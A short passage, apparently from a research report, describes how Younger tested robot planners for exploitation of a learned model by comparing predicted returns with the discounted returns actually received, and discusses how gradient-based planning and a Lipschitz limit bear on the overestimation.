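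Younger tested for exploitation by comparing each executed plan's predicted return with the discounted return the robot then received. With ten-step plans, every planner overestimated its return by 2.05 to 2.19, a large error when average returns per episode were mostly below 2. Some of this overestimation was expected, because Younger trained the value network to estimate better-than-average outcomes. The planner that used the model's gradients overestimated no more than those that only sampled, so there was no sign that gradients made exploitation worse. The comparison pools models with and without a Lipschitz limit, so it does not show whether the limit reduced the overestimation.
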